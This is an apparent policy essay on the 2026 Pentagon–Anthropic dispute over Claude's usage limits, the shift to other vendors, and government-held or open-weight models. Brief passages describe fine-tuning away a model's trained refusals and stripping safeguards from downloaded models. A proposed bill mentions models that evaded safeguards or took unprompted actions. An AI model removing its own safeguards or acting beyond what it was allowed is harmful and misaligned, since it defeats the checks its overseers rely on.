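The Pentagon argues that the president and Congress should decide how the military fights because they answer to voters. The law already restricts weapons and surveillance, so in the Pentagon's view, an unelected company such as Anthropic substitutes its judgment for theirs when it adds its own restrictions. The Pentagon also argues that commanders cannot base plans on a tool whose maker may object to the mission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates.

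Anthropic accepts the point about accountability. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He disagrees about whether existing law is adequate and whether a company has to sell its product for work it considers unsafe or wrong. A seller's right to decline is hard to dispute, and Thayer grants that a company may "decline its business." Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any vendor. If the Pentagon and a vendor cannot agree on terms, they can stop working together, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

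That would have settled the contract issue. The Pentagon also had some reason to look at its contractors, since it had first received Claude through Palantir. A limit the Pentagon had rejected in its own contract could still apply to a contractor's product. But this does not justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, which Lin found he had no legal authority to impose.

Anthropic has a stronger case for its limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance. A developer that has tested a model knows a good deal about how it fails, so its warning that the model is not ready to choose targets alone deserves as much weight as an aircraft maker's load limit. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind technology is a political question, and knowing how to train a model gives a company no special authority to answer it. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute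 for Public Law* calls such restrictions "reverse regulation," in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a technology, though it acknowledges that these terms are generally legal and common. The better remedy, as the title suggests, is for Congress to write the rule. Anthropic could reasonably reply that Congress has not done so, and that the company need not sell surveillance tools in the meantime.

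Hegseth's word "veto" overstates what a fixed contract limit does. Officers who know in advance that they may not use Claude for a task can plan to use something else. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested a different arrangement in December 2025, in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject the suggestion, because commanders could not know the company's answer when making their plans. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

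### The move away from Claude

In early March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Work on the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster.

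It is less clear whether the last tenth moved on time. Michael's 90% was a spoken estimate from an official with a strong incentive to report success. Toh and Mullins wrote on October 26 that it was still uncertain whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite about the difficulty of removing Claude are weak evidence against Michael's account, because they date from March, when the work had barely begun.

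Even if some work remained, six months was fairly quick for replacing a model that the military had built into classified systems. In this case, lock-in to the model was costly but manageable because the Pentagon had competing frontier models to turn to and Palantir's software could run them. Palantir itself stayed, and a platform that accepts many models may entrench the company that owns it, even though it makes each model company easier to replace.

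In April, a month after the designation, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cited the government's work with Anthropic on Mythos as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. That work also suggests that officials could not get everything they wanted from Anthropic's competitors.

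### Several vendors and broader terms

Michael now says that relying on a single model was a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its competitors. In May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight firms. According to Toh and Mullins, its deals with Anthropic's competitors appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can drop one that raises its prices or rejects a term, as long as it keeps the others connected and tested.

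Buying from several suppliers gives less protection against problems they all share. Each company decides what goes into the next version of its model, and the government has conceded that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models. Their employees may also object to military work. Staff from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic eight years after protests ended Google's role in Maven. The group was probably far smaller than the one that protested in 2018, but it came from companies the Pentagon now relies on more heavily.

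The "any lawful use" term covers only the limits a company writes into its contract. Anthropic also restricts Claude through training, and a model can refuse a lawful request that its contract allows. The Pentagon itself told the California court that Anthropic could secretly change the model's behavior before delivering it, regardless of the contract. Judge Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic the designation. If the Pentagon's fear is sound, the term cannot protect it from similar changes by OpenAI, Google or xAI either.

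OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer." Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. That description may be unfair, since he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business. But if the layer blocks some uses, the Pentagon still depends on OpenAI's judgment about which ones. OpenAI has given up the kind of limit over which Anthropic lost its contracts if the layer blocks nothing.

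The Pentagon's victory in the appeals court could also reduce the number of companies willing to sell to it. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA expects the ruling to create uncertainty for commercial technology firms that want national security work. Trade associations told the California court that their members had already had contracts cancelled and might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude. These groups represent vendors, so they have an interest in stressing the damage. OpenAI and xAI have joined GenAI.mil since the designation, which suggests that the largest companies will still sell. Smaller contractors are at greater risk because they cannot easily rebuild a product around a different model.

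Congress is also considering a way to reduce lock-in. The House and Senate versions of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill would both make government purpose rights the default in contracts, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Those rights would let a second contractor maintain the software. The Senate version defines them more narrowly and does not say how they would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. Neither version had become law when Field compared them in July, and the chambers would first have to agree on one text.

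That omission matters a great deal for AI, because frontier models are commercial products and often reach the military through another company's platform. A default that covered these products would make it easier to replace Palantir as the maintainer of the Maven Smart System, but it would not require Anthropic or OpenAI to train the next model the way the Pentagon wants.

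## The case for government-owned and open-weight models

The dispute with Anthropic strengthened an older argument that the government should hold some models itself. The argument has four premises: some military uses are too important to depend on a company's consent; holding the weights removes that dependence; a model the government can hold is good enough for those uses; and the government can keep it secure. Some people who accept all four want the government to train its own frontier model. Others want it to copy a model whose weights a company has already published, which costs far less.

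### Who wants the government to hold the model

Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, objected in *A retired general's warning* (2026) that the Pentagon buys access to AI that private companies continue to train and test by their own rules. He called for open-source models that the United States and its closest allies could "control, audit, and deploy without external constraint." The government might train them itself, work with research institutions, or commission open-weight models designed for defense.

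Dees compares AI to warships and writes, "We build our own ships," but private shipyards build the Navy's new ships, and the Navy controls them because it takes delivery. His comparison therefore supports giving the government a copy of a model's weights, whoever trained the model. Publishing the weights also gives China a copy, so an open-weight model can't be reserved for allies.

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, had called for more than this before the dispute began. They wanted the government to build data centers, train models in them, organize public data for training and hire the necessary staff, while private industry continued to build its own AI. They also wanted to regulate AI companies somewhat like public utilities. One of their reasons was that a contractor might withhold a critical product because its leaders disagreed with the government.

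Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, replied a month later in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). He asked when a major technology firm had ever done such a thing, and wrote that he couldn't picture a successful company doing it. But Sitaraman and Pascal were right that the risk was real. Google had already left Project Maven when Lockwood wrote, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. Anthropic's case is less clear-cut, since it refused a new contract term and the government then ordered its own agencies to stop using Claude.

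Lockwood is more convincing on cost and staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expected "more affordable mission-driven staff," but he answered that nobody who can build a leading model is affordable by a taxpayer's standards. He added that training frontier models in parallel with the companies is too expensive even for a government. He preferred the Energy Department's practice of hiring contractors to run its national laboratories and working with industry on their supercomputers.

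Those laboratories have since tried something similar with AI. Nextgov/FCW's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI developed for work on nuclear weapons safety, which does not need to connect to anything outside the laboratories' secure perimeter. A closed model can evidently work inside a government facility if the vendor values the customer enough.

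The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most ambitious proposal. In November 2024 it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. It proposed giving leading AI and cloud companies long-term contracts, so the program would not necessarily have led to government ownership.

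Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the main objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that China would not tolerate a US project to gain a decisive advantage and might sabotage it, for example through cyberattacks on the project's data centers. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI and Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, so both had ties to the commercial system that such a project might displace. Their objection is serious for a race to build superintelligence, but it has little bearing on whether an agency should keep its own copy of a model that summarizes drone reports.

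### What the Pentagon meant by its own models

In March 2026, news spread that the Pentagon was making its own language models to replace Claude. The story came from an interview Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, gave to Bloomberg. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the department was working to "develop alternatives" and, more specifically, to install a different large language model.

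Stanley used "government-owned" to describe the computers that would host the models. He said the department was pursuing "multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments," according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, which named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates. The engineering work he mentioned was probably fitting commercial models to military networks. By September, ChatGPT and Grok had taken over much of what Claude used to do.

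MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was also discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could process such data but not be trained on it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that the training would take place in a data center cleared for classified projects. According to The Decoder, tests on unclassified data would come first, company staff would need security clearances, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Owning the data would not by itself give the Pentagon the resulting weights.

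Open-weight models entered the Pentagon's plans in May, when it made agreements with eight companies. Emil Michael, its technology chief, called open source "a new effort here at the department," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The eight included the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which the Pentagon can inspect and modify. The announcements did not include prices or a date for the models' arrival on classified networks.

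In November the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, and he said its mission was to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence." Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programs and partnerships would continue. One of those programs, the Maven Smart System, belongs to Palantir, so "sovereign" evidently does not mean government-owned.

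### How to adapt an open-weight model

The agency with the drone tool could adapt an open-weight model in a few weeks if it had the right staff. Its engineers would download the weights of a model whose licence permits military use, check that nobody had altered the file, and carry it to an isolated network. Before changing the model, they would run it on their test set of old reports. Clearer instructions, or a search tool that finds related reports, might improve the summaries enough that the model would not need changing.

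If not, they would fine-tune it. The software gives the model an old report and has it predict the analyst's approved summary one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Wherever the model gave a low probability to the word the analyst chose, the software adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After a few thousand reports, the model's summaries resemble the analysts'.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing, so engineers often train an adapter instead. In low-rank adaptation, a common method, they leave each large table of weights, *W*, unchanged and add the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many.

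Analysts can then compare pairs of summaries, and another round of training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. The engineers test the result on reports they kept out of training, check that it hasn't lost other skills, and apply for security approval. When the publisher releases a better model, the engineers have to repeat much of this work, because an adapter works only with the weights it was made for.

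Scale AI built Defense Llama, released in November 2024, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy. Meta's terms had prohibited military use, but the company made an exception for US national security work at about the time of the launch. The publisher's consent therefore mattered even for an open-weight model, though only at the start.

Defense Llama also showed that fine-tuning does not guarantee useful advice. Scale AI published an advertisement in which the model suggested bombs for destroying a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. One advertisement is a small sample, but companies usually advertise with their better examples.

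Newer start-ups promise models that are suited to military work and run without a cloud connection. Smack Technologies, co-founded by a former Marine special operator, raised $32 million to train AI on combat data, according to Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. The Army is also developing models and tools for soldiers' operational problems through Project Aria. Sherman Williams, an investor in defense start-ups, says the new companies are adapting open models for classified networks and for troops in the field, not trying to outdo OpenAI.

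An agency that holds the weights of an open model can also fine-tune away refusals that the publisher trained into it, without asking anyone. The "any lawful use" term does not cover those refusals. The Pentagon would still depend on the publisher for the next version, but a publisher that changed its mind could not take back the copy the Pentagon already had.

### How far behind open models are

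The best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open models trail closed ones often amount to comparisons between China and the United States. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China's most advanced AI was generally considered about seven months behind. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cited assessments later in the year that put Chinese open models three to six months behind the best American closed ones.

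In a joint report on these models in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that a six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity and other critical areas. Their main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American AI developer had found in September that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months. The larger change is that anyone can now download a model with this ability and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

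The Pentagon has good reason to avoid Chinese open-weight models, but American ones lag behind them. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. By late July, American companies were scrambling to catch up with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron and other American open models therefore probably trail the best closed models by more than the three to seven months estimated for Chinese open models.

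That gap probably matters little for the drone tool, because summarizing a report is much easier than building a cyberattack tool, and fine-tuning on the agency's own examples can make up for some lack of general ability. Closed models can also lose some of their lead while waiting for security reviews. ChatGPT's delay in reaching GenAI.mil was long enough for an open model to catch up with the version under review, though Google's same-day update of Gemini shows that such delays aren't inevitable.

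Williams argues that a model "85% as capable" as GPT-5 is better if it runs on a battlefield network and troops can't reach the data center running GPT-5. His 85% is an illustration, and he invests in companies that sell such models, but his point about connections is sound. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks limits its models to the cloud, which the company presents as a safeguard against their direct use in weapons. Data centers are also targets, and Iran targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

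An open model is a poor substitute in cyber operations, where a few months' lead may decide whether an attacker or a defender finds a flaw first. The NSA turned to Anthropic's Mythos even after the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

### What it takes to keep a model secure

Running a model on an isolated government network keeps an agency's questions and data away from the model's maker. Microsoft (2026) made a similar case to businesses in an August letter, arguing that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Microsoft sells the cloud services that many of those customers would use to run the models.

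Isolation does less to prevent leaks inside the government. Training a model on secrets could expose them to the wrong people (Fortune, 2026). If an agency fine-tunes one model on drone reports from two operations, an analyst cleared for only one might get details of the other in an answer, because the model does not store access permissions with what it has learned. To reduce this risk, the agency could train a separate adapter for each operation, or leave the secrets in a database that checks each user's clearance before passing any text to the model.

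Whoever holds the weights also has to guard, test and update them. A thief would gain nothing by taking the original weights of an adapted open model, since they are already public, but the agency would need to protect the adapter and any secrets in it. A frontier model the government trained itself would be a far more valuable target.

Open weights also let attackers study the public model at leisure for inputs that make it fail, then try the same inputs on the military's version. Supporters of open models can point to a long record with open-source software. CSIS notes that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites all run on systems derived from Linux. But programmers can read Linux line by line and repair it, and nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behavior.

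The companies have had security failures too. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, which suggests the company kept those separate from its office systems. But OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, and one such break-in doesn't show that the company could protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

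Government custody isn't clearly safer. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the NSA, and criminals and foreign governments soon used some of them. The NSA had strong reasons to protect those tools and more experience keeping secrets than almost any other organization.

Congress may at least require the companies to report more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their model weights and report past cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw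 or worrying behavior. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

The bill would not fully cover the alternatives to those companies. A start-up that adapts open models might never have a contract large enough for the bill to apply. The bill places its duties on contractors, so they apparently would not apply to a model that Pentagon staff trained and ran themselves. If the government holds more of its own models, Congress will need a similar way to learn when one leaks or misbehaves.

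Dees wants elected officials and accountable military leaders to set the limits on military AI, but government control brings accountability only if outsiders can see who is in charge. After the November renaming, the Super Intelligence Office removed the names of all but its top two officials from its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System program.

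### Chinese weights and the supply chain

The House report concentrates on American businesses, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and work well. These models could also reach the Pentagon through its suppliers. Anyone can download a model, adapt it and rename it, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that users of the new product may not be told where it came from. A military start-up could offer a tool without revealing, or even knowing, that it was built on a Chinese model.

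The chairmen compare this with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove from American telephone networks. Removing Chinese models could also take years and cost billions, according to their public findings, which Smalley (2026) summarizes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The comparison is imperfect because a company can sometimes replace a model by connecting its software to another one. The comparison fits better for products that several firms have built in layers, where nobody has a full list of the parts.

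Some US agencies have been less wary than others. A Cyber Command official told Axios in April that the command could switch between models, including ones developed outside the United States, though he did not necessarily mean Chinese ones.

Politicians disagree about how to handle open-weight models. In July the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit models like Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Business Software Alliance wants to keep open-weight models available because they lower costs, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). A rule that favored American models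 would be more useful to the Pentagon than a general limit on open weights, which would also take away the models it could most easily own.

### France, Israel and China

Other governments divide the work differently. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a study of nine countries and territories that found four approaches, from outsourcing to publicly run AI. China directs civilian technology and companies toward military needs under a policy it calls military-civil fusion. The House committees devoted an annex of their report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force.

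France has come closest to the arrangement Dees wants. In 2024 its armed forces ministry created AMIAD, a defense AI agency with its own engineers and a classified supercomputer. The ministry then signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that publishes the weights of many of its models, to run Mistral's AI on infrastructure that France controls. France still buys its models, but it buys them from a domestic supplier and has an agency able to test and adapt them. France's independence is limited, though, because the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise helped supply the supercomputer.

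Israel builds more of its own military AI and has been more exposed to a cutoff. The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. The unit also stored a huge archive of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. After The Guardian revealed this in August 2025, Microsoft investigated, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the archive and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, which would leave the unit dependent on another American company.
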